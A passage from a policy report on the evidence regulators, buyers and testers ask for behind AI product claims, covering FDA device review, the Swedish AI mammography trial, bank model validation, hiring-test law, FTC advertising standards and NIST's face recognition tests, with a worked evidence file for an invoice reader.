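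In its trial, IDx-DR caught 87.2% of cases, against a target of 85% set in advance, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients, against a target of 82.5%. Only about 200 participants had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of cases caught ran from about 82% to 91%. The trial therefore did not show with 95% confidence that the true rate was above 85%.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA described the evidence it would like for AI devices. Test data should be separate from training data, come from several sites and represent the US patients on whom the device will be used. Companies should report confidence intervals and separate results for groups such as women and older patients. The labelling should explain the device's inputs, outputs, performance and known limits. These are recommendations, so a company can propose another approach, but reviewers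 can ask for more data before they clear a device.

### What the public can see of the evidence

Much of this evidence stays in the company's application, and the FDA publishes only a summary. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the summaries for 691 devices cleared up to mid-2023. Almost half did not report the study design, and more than half did not report how much data the company used for training. About 95% gave no demographic information about the patients. So a hospital with many elderly patients usually couldn't tell from the summary whether the company had tested the device on elderly people.

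The application may include studies that the summary leaves out, and some companies publish their studies in journals. But evidence about whether patients do better is rare in journals too. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Its researchers used automated literature searches and links to trial registrations in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed some studies, though probably not hundreds. The figure of 3 excludes devices tested only for accuracy. A device that measures the heart's pumping capacity, for example, can be shown to be accurate without a trial of whether patients live longer.

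Longer summaries wouldn't necessarily help. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) hypothesize that a summary can be full of technical and procedural detail and still give outsiders little information for assessing fairness. They say this hypothesis needs testing.

### Updating a cleared device

A significant change to a device normally needs a new application. This protects patients from untested versions, but it can discourage a company from fixing a known weakness. A *predetermined change control plan*, which the company submits with its application, is meant to solve this problem. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can later make the changes it covers without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

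Under FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new makes of scanner, then test each new version on 500 fresh X-rays that show a collapsed lung. The company could release a version only if the lower confidence bound on sensitivity was at least 90%, with a similar rule for false alarms. A version that found 465 of the 500 would pass, with a lower bound of about 91%. One that found 455 would fail, with a lower bound of about 89%, and the company would have to keep selling the old version.

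The plan wouldn't let the company add pneumonia to the list of conditions the software detects, because that would change the intended use. The plan also works only for changes the company can foresee. A developer that builds on someone else's language model may not know what the next version will do differently, so it would find it hard to write a plan for it.

### Software outside device review

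In 2016 Congress removed some software for clinicians from the legal definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says the software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, so the chest X-ray tool would not qualify. It has to work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions. It also has to explain the basis for its recommendations well enough that the professional doesn't rely mainly on the software. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls this last condition difficult for developers.

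The FDA interpreted these criteria more generously in guidance issued on 6 January 2026. It had previously objected to software that gave a single recommendation instead of several options. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will now exercise enforcement discretion if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This means the FDA chooses not to apply the device rules, and it could reverse that choice without a new law.

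Small differences in design can determine whether software needs review. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* gives the example of a program that predicts heart disease from established data, such as weight, smoking history and blood pressure. The program can avoid device review, but would need it if it added unvalidated inputs or predicted an imminent event. On that reasoning, a sepsis alert like Epic's would seem to be a device.

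The exemption depends on clinicians catching the software's mistakes, but developers don't have to show how often clinicians catch them. A doctor who has agreed with a program 50 times in a row may not look closely at the next recommendation, even if the program explains it well. The argument for the exemption is that doctors already use textbooks and calculators without FDA approval, and requiring a clinical study for every such aid would leave doctors with fewer aids.

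The FDA made two other changes that week. It withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. The guidance had explained how to show that a program's output is linked to the condition in question, that the program computes the output correctly, and that the output is useful in the intended patients. Companies still need evidence for devices under review, but they have one less official description of good evidence. The FDA also decided not to focus on general wellness products that take measurements such as blood glucose, as National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports.

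### Disclosures for predictive tools in health records

Hospitals have had another source of information about predictive software, such as tools that estimate which patients will return after discharge. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers that supply predictive tools with certified software have had to tell users 31 things about each tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how its developer validated it and how well it performs. Developers also have to manage each tool's risks. The rule never set a minimum accuracy,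 so a developer could disclose a poor result and still comply.

ONC proposed removing these requirements in December 2025 and has now done so. The final rule came out in October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC dropped much of the rest of its plan. It had proposed eliminating 34 of its 60 certification criteria, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains, but removed 14. It kept the proposal on predictive tools even though a large majority of the public comments on it were opposed.

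ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination rules. It expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*), so that figure isn't an estimate of what the AI disclosures cost.

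The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. ONC is probably right that a nurse on shift doesn't read them, but some commenters pointed out that the main readers are the people who choose and oversee a hospital's software. They could consult the disclosures before buying a tool and later check whether it performed as described. ONC's point about the FDA is also only partly convincing, because many predictive tools in health records don't go through device review.

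From the end of December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in its contract. It can also keep its own records of how often staff overrule a tool. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human reviewers raised the total to 84%, approving more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The AI may have been designed to pass uncertain cases to people, so this share isn't an error rate. A civil liberties group obtained the pilot's records through a lawsuit. Without them, nobody outside the programme would know how much the result depended on human review.

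### A trial of 106,000 women

The Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography is an example of very strong evidence for one task. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score, and a second radiologist read only those with the highest scores.

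To measure sensitivity, the researchers also had to count the cancers that screening missed, so they waited to see which women received a diagnosis before their next screening. Gommers and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings | 82 | 93 |
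| Sensitivity | 338 of 420, or 80.5% | 262 of 355, or 73.8% |

False alarms were no more common with AI, and radiologists did about 44% fewer readings. The advantage in sensitivity is less certain than the trial's size might suggest, because only 775 women were diagnosed with cancer. Allowing for chance alone, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 13 percentage points.

The two groups were the same size and chosen at random, so about the same number of women in each should have had cancer, yet the AI group had 65 more diagnoses. Some of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the follow-up ended, and others might never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises sensitivity. The number of cancers that surfaced between screenings is a better guide to whether women benefited, and the 12% reduction in that number could have been due to chance. The trial therefore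 gives very good evidence that AI-supported screening is no worse than standard screening and takes much less work, but weaker evidence that it is better for patients.

The trial took almost five years from the first participant to these results, and radiologists did about 171,000 readings. They would have done most of that work anyway, because the trial was part of Sweden's normal screening programme, so the main drawback was the wait. The trial tested version 1.7 of Transpara, which has since had newer releases. A buyer of a newer version has to either assume it is at least as good or ask for a smaller test comparing the two.

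### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Regulators can also let a company start using its product under close supervision, then relax the supervision as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

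By the rule of three, finding no unsafe prescriptions among the first 100 would put the true rate below about 3%, and finding none among 500, below about 0.6%. That seems reasonable evidence for acne creams, which seldom cause serious harm, but it would be far too little for drugs that can kill. Weekly samples are better at detecting a large change than a rare error. If 1% of prescriptions were unsafe, a sample of 20 would have only an 18% chance of including one.

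The evidence also depends on how the physicians review the prescriptions. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may be inclined to agree with it, and one who sees only the photographs and answers that the AI saw could miss what the AI missed. The test would be stronger if some physicians prescribed for the same patients without knowing the AI's choice.

Utah's pilot will produce results much faster than the Swedish trial did, and those results will be for the version patients are using. But the pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show whether these patients do better or worse than people who see a doctor.

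### Independent validation in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to set aside for losses. In 2011, after the financial crisis, US regulators issued guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong. Its central idea was that people who didn't build the model and don't benefit from its use should test it. They examine whether its design makes sense, whether it still works as conditions change, and whether its predictions come true.

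For instance, a model might predict that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default. If 210 default, the difference could easily be due to chance, but if 300 do, the model is clearly too optimistic, and the validator should report this to managers who can restrict its use. The guidance also applied to models that banks bought from vendors. A vendor's test results were useful, but regulators still expected the bank to check the model against its own customers.

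This arrangement puts the burden of proof on the buyer, which knows its loans better than any vendor does. It works because large banks can afford validation teams and have supervisors who inspect them. But the validators are the bank's employees or consultants, so they are less independent than an outside regulator.

On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance still emphasizes independent challenge and vendor oversight, according to Reg Alert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), but lets banks do less to manage the risk of less important models.

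The new guidance is also weaker. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one regulator as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* adds that regulators can still criticise a bank if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank that skips validation may therefore face no criticism until one of these problems occurs.

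The guidance covers conventional AI models but excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It applies to a model that predicts defaults from income and credit history, but not to a language model that summarises loan applications, even if a loan officer relies on the summary. The regulators plan to ask for information about these newer systems, which banks understand least. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. Separate guidance may be justified, since a summary is harder to check against an outcome than a predicted default is.

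### Tests for a particular job

US employment law dealt with something like the benchmark problem in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company, required applicants for many jobs to have a high-school diploma and pass two general aptitude tests. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had no evidence that they predicted who would do the work well. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, holding that a test must measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

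The federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978, describe three ways an employer can show that a test is related to a job. The test can be a sample of the work itself, such as a typing test for a typist. The employer can also show that people with higher scores later perform better in the job, or that the test measures a trait the job requires. Evidence from one employer can support using a test at another only if the jobs involve much the same work.

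Comparing scores with later performance takes more people than many employers have. Selection test scores often correlate with performance at only about 0.2 to 0.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, an employer would need about 194 employees with both a test score and a performance rating. The employer also has ratings only for the people it hired, so it can't learn how the rejected applicants would have done. A vendor of CV-screening software could pool results from many customers, but would first have to show that the jobs were similar enough.

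The guidelines require this evidence only if a test has an adverse impact, which usually means that one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer can therefore skip validation, even for a useless test, if the test rejects every group at similar rates. Federal enforcement has also become less likely since an April 2025 executive order made cases that depend on unequal effects a low priority for agencies, although applicants can still sue.

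New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that relies heavily on such tools to choose among applicants must have had an independent audit within the past year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest share for any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 27% of women, the women's *impact ratio* is 27/30, or 0.9. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these.

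The audit doesn't measure whether the tool selects people who can do the job. Software that chose applicants by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 but wouldn't help the employer find qualified people. The ratios would also be close to 1 if the software passed the best-qualified men and the least-qualified women at equal rates. The law doesn't require results by age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, though the result could help an applicant who sues under other laws.

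Few employers seem to publish audits. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough for the law to apply.

### The sectors compared

| | Claim | Evidence | Who checks | When it is rechecked |
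|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | The device is safe and effective for its intended use | Performance tests, often with a comparison to an older device | The FDA | When a significant change falls outside an accepted plan |
| Health-record disclosures (until 28 December 2026) | The tool performs as its developer describes | The developer's own validation results | The hospital, if it reads them | When the developer updates the information |
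| Utah's acne pilot | The AI prescribes appropriately from a short list | Physicians' reviews of real prescriptions | Physicians | Every week after the 500th patient |
| Bank models | The model is sound enough for the bank's use of it | Design reviews and comparisons with actual outcomes | People in or hired by the bank who didn't build the model | Periodically, depending on the model's importance |
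| Federal guidelines on hiring tests | The test is related to the job | Work samples, or scores compared with performance | The employer, then an agency or court if someone complains | No fixed date |
| New York City's bias audits | None about accuracy | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | An independent auditor | Every year |

Only the FDA normally examines the evidence before a product goes on sale. Banks and employers that buy a product examine the evidence themselves, and a regulator or court may never look at it.

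### Why general tools are mostly outside

All of these regimes start from a particular use, which a general-purpose tool doesn't have. A chatbot developer can usually avoid device review by stating that the chatbot isn't for diagnosis, even though many people will ask it to check photographs of their moles. Regulating every possible use would be impractical, but regulators could still cover the uses a vendor advertises.

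The Swedish trial is an extreme case of testing, which is also commonly criticized for its cost. If every claim needed a trial like that, most AI products would be obsolete before anyone could sell them. But a bank can compare its predicted defaults with the real ones using records it already has, and Utah's physicians can review 500 prescriptions in a few weeks or months. FDA change plans also show that a regulator can allow frequent updates without giving up on testing.

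A more serious difficulty is defining an error. A borrower either repays a loan or doesn't, but no later event shows whether a summary of a meeting was accurate and complete. Errors are much easier to define in tasks like reading invoice totals, where anyone can look up the answer.

Regulators' legal authority is limited too. The FDA protects patients, bank supervisors protect the financial system, and employment law protects applicants from discrimination, but no US agency is responsible for ensuring that office software works. Legislators have generally left such products to contracts and advertising law, on the reasonable view that a buyer can often recover the money lost to a misread invoice, while the harm from a missed cancer may be irreversible. That reasoning is weaker when the software harms someone other than the buyer, such as a tenant wrongly rejected by a landlord's screening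 software.

US regulators were relaxing their requirements in 2026. Within ten months, federal agencies eased the rules on clinical software and the guidance on bank models, and finalised the removal of disclosure requirements for predictive tools in health records. They argued that the old requirements were expensive and delayed useful products. An agency that is withdrawing a disclosure rule for software that predicts illness is unlikely to support a new one for lower-risk software, such as tools that summarise meetings.

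## Which claims should need proof, how much, and from whom

No US agency is responsible for ensuring that an invoice reader works, so advertising law and customers are the main checks on a vendor that advertises "reads 99% of invoice totals correctly". People disagree about whether these checks are enough.

### Five competing rules

The present rule requires a vendor to have a reasonable basis for its claims but does not specify how much evidence is enough. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told lawmakers in April 2026 that the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). Advertising lawyers Lustigman and Greenbaum also say that the standard is the same for AI as for anything else, but that AI makes the evidence harder to gather, judge and keep current (2026, *Substantiate Your AI Claims Before They Become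 AI-Washing Challenges*).

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group, puts more trust in competition. It told the FTC that people can compare AI companies' claims, test rival products and switch, and that Google quickly revised a chatbot after the public criticised its false answers. ICLE accepts careful FTC cases over false advertising. But its comment is mostly about political slant in chatbots, and its argument suits that problem better than reliability on specific tasks. Thousands of people can see a strange chatbot answer and complain about it, while a misread invoice total goes unnoticed unless someone checks. Customers would be slow to leave a vendor whose product misreads invoices, and in the meantime they might choose the vendor with the boldest advertisement.

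Another option is to make vendors publish results in a fixed format so that buyers can compare products. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to make Workado disclose its tools' efficacy on its website. NIST is drafting a standard that lists what public documentation of models and datasets should or could include. Hugging Face's *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025) recommends test results that both people and machines can read.

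Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, is wary of requiring too much disclosure. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026) notes that information is costly and that car buyers don't need to know how an engine works. An AI product's accuracy on its advertised task is more like a car's fuel economy than its engine design, so buyers probably could use it. Mufarrige also wants rules to be narrow, rest on strong evidence and fix a clearly defined market failure. A disclosure rule for every AI product would have trouble meeting those conditions, since nobody knows how common overstated accuracy claims are. A rule for one kind of product, such as detectors of AI-written text, would have a better chance.

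Researchers at Princeton want the proof required to depend on the possible harm. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets, based on the consequences of failure, before entering service, and suggests a similar approach for AI. EPIC and the Center for AI and Digital Policy went further in the Workado case and asked the FTC to require outside testing, but it refused.

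| Rule | What the invoice vendor would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | Hold adequate tests when the advertisement runs | "Adequate" is vague, and buyers don't see the tests |
| Buyers and competition | Avoid outright deception | Buyers seldom notice rare errors |
| Fixed disclosure | Publish the sample, result and limits in a standard form | A complete form can describe a bad test |
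| Proof scaled to harm | Meet a standard set for financial errors | Someone has to rank the harms |
| Outside testing | Have someone else test the product first | Cost, delay and a shortage of testers |

These rules could be combined. The reasonable-basis rule would still apply to every vendor, and any advertised rate would need a short disclosure beside it. Outside testing would be compulsory only where errors seriously harm people who can't protect themselves. How well this would work depends on what the vendor claims.

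### What different claims assert

The case for requiring proof of a stated rate, such as "95% accurate", is that the vendor chose the number and buyers will assume it came from a test. Lustigman and Greenbaum would ask how the vendor measured accuracy, on what data and under what conditions. The main argument against a strict duty is that it penalises the vendor who gives a figure and spares the one who says "highly accurate". That argument justifies asking more of the vague vendor rather than accepting unsupported numbers.

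A vendor that claims its software is more accurate than a rival product or a professional should have to test both on the same items and report the results item by item, because two overall scores may not be enough to show a real difference. Suppose software misreads 30 of 1,000 invoices and clerks misread 40 of the same 1,000, for scores of 97% and 96%. If 28 of those invoices were misread by both, the software alone misread 2 and the clerks alone misread 12. If the software and clerks were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. But if only 5 invoices were misread by both, the split is 25 to 35, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

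Who the clerks were also matters, because temporary staff working at speed are easier to beat than a buyer's own accounts team. A vendor doesn't have to test against every rival and every kind of worker, because it can say which comparison it did make.

A vendor can't prove a claim of "no hallucinations" with test cases, however many it runs. It can sometimes rule out a narrow kind of error by design. Software that checks every citation against a database before displaying it shouldn't cite a case that doesn't exist, unless the check has a bug. It can still cite a real case that doesn't support the point. The vendor should therefore either name the error its design excludes or replace "no" with an upper limit on the error rate, supported by tests.

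A warning in the small print doesn't correct a headline that promises perfection, even if professionals know that no software is perfect. AI companies do give warnings, and ICLE quotes OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%". The FTC repeats the point about small print in its proposed statement on AI accuracy, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*.

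Some claims name a job without giving a number, such as "Automates your accounts payable". A buyer will assume that the vendor has tried the product on that job and that it mostly works, and may also assume that nobody has to check the output. Lustigman and Greenbaum give the example of "AI-powered customer service" in which the AI only suggests replies and a person approves each one. Two arguments against requiring proof are that almost every product description names some job and that the claim implies no obvious pass mark. A moderate duty would require the vendor to test the product on the named job and give the result to anyone who asks. The product would have to reach a set accuracy only if errors are dangerous.

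An invoice vendor might advertise a general benchmark score, such as that its product runs on a model that scored 94% on a test of document reasoning. This can be true and still suggest something false about the product. Lustigman and Greenbaum warn that a company shouldn't automatically treat its supplier's marketing as evidence for its own claims. But banning the score would be a mistake, because it is free information that can help a buyer make a shortlist. The vendor should state beside the score that it is for the model, and whether anyone has tested the finished product. If the vendor advertises "94% accurate on your invoices", it is stating a rate for the product and needs the same proof as for any other stated rate.

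### How harm and human review change the burden

Princeton University's comment distinguishes software that assists a person from software that acts alone. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone. The amount of testing a vendor needs can therefore depend on whether a person reviews the agent's work.

Suppose a company wants fewer than 1 in 1,000 invoices to go through with a wrong total. If nobody reviews the software's output, the vendor needs 2,995 test invoices without an error. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the software itself can be wrong on up to 5 in 1,000, and 598 error-free invoices are enough.

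But the vendor then has to prove that reviewers catch 80% of errors. It could plant 100 errors among ordinary invoices, and the reviewers would have to catch at least 87 to show this with 95% confidence. The planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones, because people who almost never see a mistake may stop looking closely. If 1 invoice in 200 has an error, planting 100 errors takes 20,000 invoices. A vendor who says "a human checks everything" without such a test has no good reason to ask for a lighter burden of proof.

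Reversibility matters as much as frequency. A supplier can usually refund an overpayment, while a deleted set of accounts may be gone for good. Princeton University points out that engineers of safety-critical systems may prefer frequent harmless failures to rare disasters. The burden should also rise when the person harmed didn't choose the product and can't test it. A workable scale might look like this:

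| Effect of an error | Example | Reasonable proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small and obvious | A bird app names the wrong species | The vendor's own test, with its size stated |
| Costly but recoverable | An invoice reader gets a total wrong | A full evidence file, open to spot checks |
| Serious for someone outside the sale | A CV screener rejects a qualified applicant | Results by group, from an outside test on cases the vendor hasn't seen |
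| Irreversible | A tool clears a patient who has cancer | A regulator's approval before sale, then monitoring |

The categories are rough. A misread invoice could bankrupt a very small company, and a buyer can turn an assistant into an unsupervised agent by removing the human reviewer. The vendor should have to plan for the uses it advertises and for the obvious ways customers will change those uses.

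### An evidence file for an invoice reader

Suppose the vendor of an invoice reader wants to advertise that version 3.2 "reads 99% of invoice totals correctly". Its file could look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Task | Read the total payable, including tax, to the cent and without human correction. A missing total is an error. |
| Population | Invoices in English that US companies with fewer than 500 employees received in the first half of 2026 |
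| Version | Product 3.2, with the exact versions of its language model, document reader and instructions |
| Sample | 4,000 invoices from 4,000 suppliers, chosen at random from customers' records and never used in development |
| Runs | All 4,000 invoices once, and 400 of them four more times |
| Result | 26 errors, or 0.65% |
| Grader check | Two people recorded each total without seeing the software's answer, and a third settled 40 disagreements |
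| Weak subgroups | 6 errors in 2,800 digital invoices, 8 in 1,000 scans and 12 in 200 handwritten invoices |
| Contrary results | A building company's own trial found 26 errors in 1,000 invoices |
| Expiry | July 2027, or any change to a component named under "Version" |

The result supports the claim. The software made 26 errors in 4,000 invoices, which gives 95% confidence that it is right on at least 99.1% of such invoices. Taking only one invoice from each supplier keeps the cases independent, but it gives a supplier that sends one invoice as much weight as one that sends hundreds.

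Customers normally process an invoice once, so running each test invoice once is enough to estimate the average accuracy they would see. The repeated runs show whether errors recur or vary from run to run. Suppose that, of the 400 invoices the vendor ran five times, the software got 395 right every time, made the same error every time on 2, and had mixed results on the other 3. Reading each invoice twice and comparing the answers would reveal some of the errors on those 3 invoices, but not the repeated errors on the other 2.

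The number of disagreements between the graders is a useful check on their work. If each grader independently gets 1 total in 200 wrong, they should disagree on about 40 of the 4,000 invoices, as they did here, and the expected number of invoices they both get wrong is only about 0.1. But a smudged digit could lead both graders and the software to misread the same total, so the vendor might compare hard-to-read totals with what the customer paid.

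The software is weakest on handwritten invoices. It got 94% of a sample of 200 right, which only supports a claim of at least 90%. This weakness also explains the 2.6% error rate in the building company's trial. If 40% of the company's invoices were handwritten and the rest were digital, the expected error rate based on the vendor's figures is 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 0.21%, or about 2.5%. The trial is consistent with the test, but it shows that the headline claim would mislead some buyers.

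The vendor could fix this by adding "94% on handwritten invoices" beside the headline. It could also make a more impressive and more honest claim by limiting it to typed invoices, on which 14 errors in 3,800 support an accuracy figure of at least 99.4%.

A few more entries would make the file harder to abuse. The vendor should record every test of this claim, including failures. If version 3.1 had failed on the same 4,000 invoices and the developers had studied its mistakes, the vendor would need to test version 3.2 on new invoices. The file should also count severe errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, separately. If none of the 26 errors was severe, the severe error rate is probably below 0.075%, but a company that processes 100,000 invoices a year could still have as many as 75 severe errors. Lustigman and Greenbaum recommend recording where the vendor uses each claim, who is responsible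 for it and when someone last reviewed it.

One line in the advertisement and a page of results would be enough for most buyers, provided that a large customer or a regulator could ask for the rest.

### How long a result lasts

Critics of testing rules say AI products change so fast that any proof is out of date before the vendor can publish it, which is partly true. Lustigman and Greenbaum note that models, datasets and suppliers' software interfaces change constantly, so a claim can become wrong even if the advertisement stays the same. The invoice vendor may not know that its supplier has changed the language model.

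The vendor can watch for silent changes cheaply by running the same 400 invoices each night and comparing the answers with the previous night's. According to the file, only about three of those invoices normally give varying answers. If 15 answers change on one night, the product has changed, even if the supplier has announced nothing. The vendor would then know to measure accuracy again, since this check only detects changes.

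Retesting is also much cheaper than the first test. The vendor already has 4,000 invoices with their correct totals, so running a new version on them takes computing time but hardly any human work. The retest also needs some new invoices, because developers gradually learn what is in the old set.

| Event | What the vendor should do |
|---|---|
| It plans to change the model, document reader or instructions | Retest before release, on the stored invoices and a fresh sample |
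| The nightly answers shift | Find the cause, and stop making the claim until a retest supports it |
| The product starts to accept another language or type of invoice | Test a sample of the new kind, which the old figure doesn't cover |
| Customers find more errors than the claim allows | Investigate, and add the reports to the file |
| A year passes with no other trigger | Test a fresh sample, because the invoices themselves may have changed |

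A one-year limit on test results is arbitrary. It seems about right for invoice totals but would be far too long for a detector of AI-written text, because new writing models appear every few weeks. A small correction to the product's menus shouldn't require a retest. For regulated devices, the FDA's change plans already let a company agree in advance on the tests a change will require.

A date also keeps the claim true for longer. "Version 3.2 read at least 99% of totals correctly in July 2026" will still be true in 2028, and a buyer can see that it's old. Without the date, the claim becomes doubtful as soon as the vendor releases version 3.3.

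### Who should run the test

A tester can be independent in some ways and not in others. One who takes no money from the vendor may still have to test on invoices the vendor supplies. A laboratory paid by the vendor can do honest work if someone else chooses the cases and publishes the result, whatever it is. So it helps to ask who pays, who picks the cases, who sees them beforehand and who decides whether to publish.

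NIST's tests of face recognition software do well on all four questions. Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on its own computers with photographs it has collected. The one-to-one test, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, is free and open to any organisation in the world, according to NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*. Taxpayers cover the cost, so NIST doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests.

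*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) explains how NIST makes the tests hard to game. NIST supplies no training images, and the software may not adapt to the photographs it processes. If the software tries to contact a server, NIST stops all of the developer's tests and deletes its reports. NIST lets each developer submit only once every four months, partly to limit how fast developers can tune their software to the test.

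Developers can't hide a bad result in NIST's face recognition test. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), every result is published with the developer's name, and a developer can withdraw only before NIST receives its software. By contrast, at least one vendor took part in Vals AI's legal research test and then kept its results private.

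NIST also reports separate error rates for different groups of people and types of photograph. Its 2019 study of demographic differences covered nearly 200 algorithms and more than 18 million images. To compare algorithms fairly, NIST holds one kind of error constant and measures the other. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID's software failed to match 1.08% of pairs of border photographs showing the same person when set to match only one in a million pairs showing different people. That ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms.

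An algorithm's ranking can depend on the task. One from the company ROC ranked fourth on mugshots but 14th when one of the photographs showed a face turned well to the side. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) reports similar shifts in NIST's tests of software that estimates people's ages. The order changed with the image resolution, the age threshold and the weight given to each age group.

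Developers can submit software to NIST that differs from the product they sell, so a company could send a better version than its customers get. Publishing results also doesn't guarantee improvement. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that gaps between demographic groups persisted in the September 2026 results. Relying on one tester is risky too. *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (Biometric Update) reports that NIST paused its face and iris tests in the summer of 2025 to upgrade its systems.

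NIST has also started to limit who can enter its test of searching for one face among many. New participants must first reach a minimum accuracy in the one-to-one test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). The rule should save computing time, but it will also keep some weak products out of the published results.

An invoice test could copy most of NIST's method for testing face recognition, since an invoice total is as easy to verify as a person's identity. Keeping the test invoices secret would be harder. NIST can run a face recognition program on its own computers without an internet connection, but many invoice readers depend on a language model on another company's servers. The tester would have to send the invoices to those servers, and so could use each one only once.

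In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that could eventually cover such tasks. Outside organisations contribute private datasets, developers volunteer their models, and NIST publishes scores with their uncertainty. An accountants' association could presumably contribute invoices. But the programme started with only three tests and results from one model (NIST, 2026), and the announcement lists image tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks but has no fixed timetable. Because the programme will test models, an invoice vendor would still have to show that its finished product performs as well as the model tested.

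Until there are enough outside tests, random spot checks would be a cheaper way to keep vendors honest. A regulator or trade body could run 200 fresh invoices through a product advertised as 99% accurate and investigate if it got more than five wrong. This test would catch about 94% of products that are 95% accurate and wrongly flag fewer than 2% of those that just meet the claim. It would miss most small exaggerations, catching only about a fifth of products that are 98% accurate. At two minutes an invoice, grading would take less than seven hours.

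### What NIST's 2026 drafts add

Two NIST drafts contain advice for vendors and testers on designing a test, but neither requires anyone to run one. The January draft on automated benchmarks covers choosing a benchmark for an objective, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff and acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every objective.

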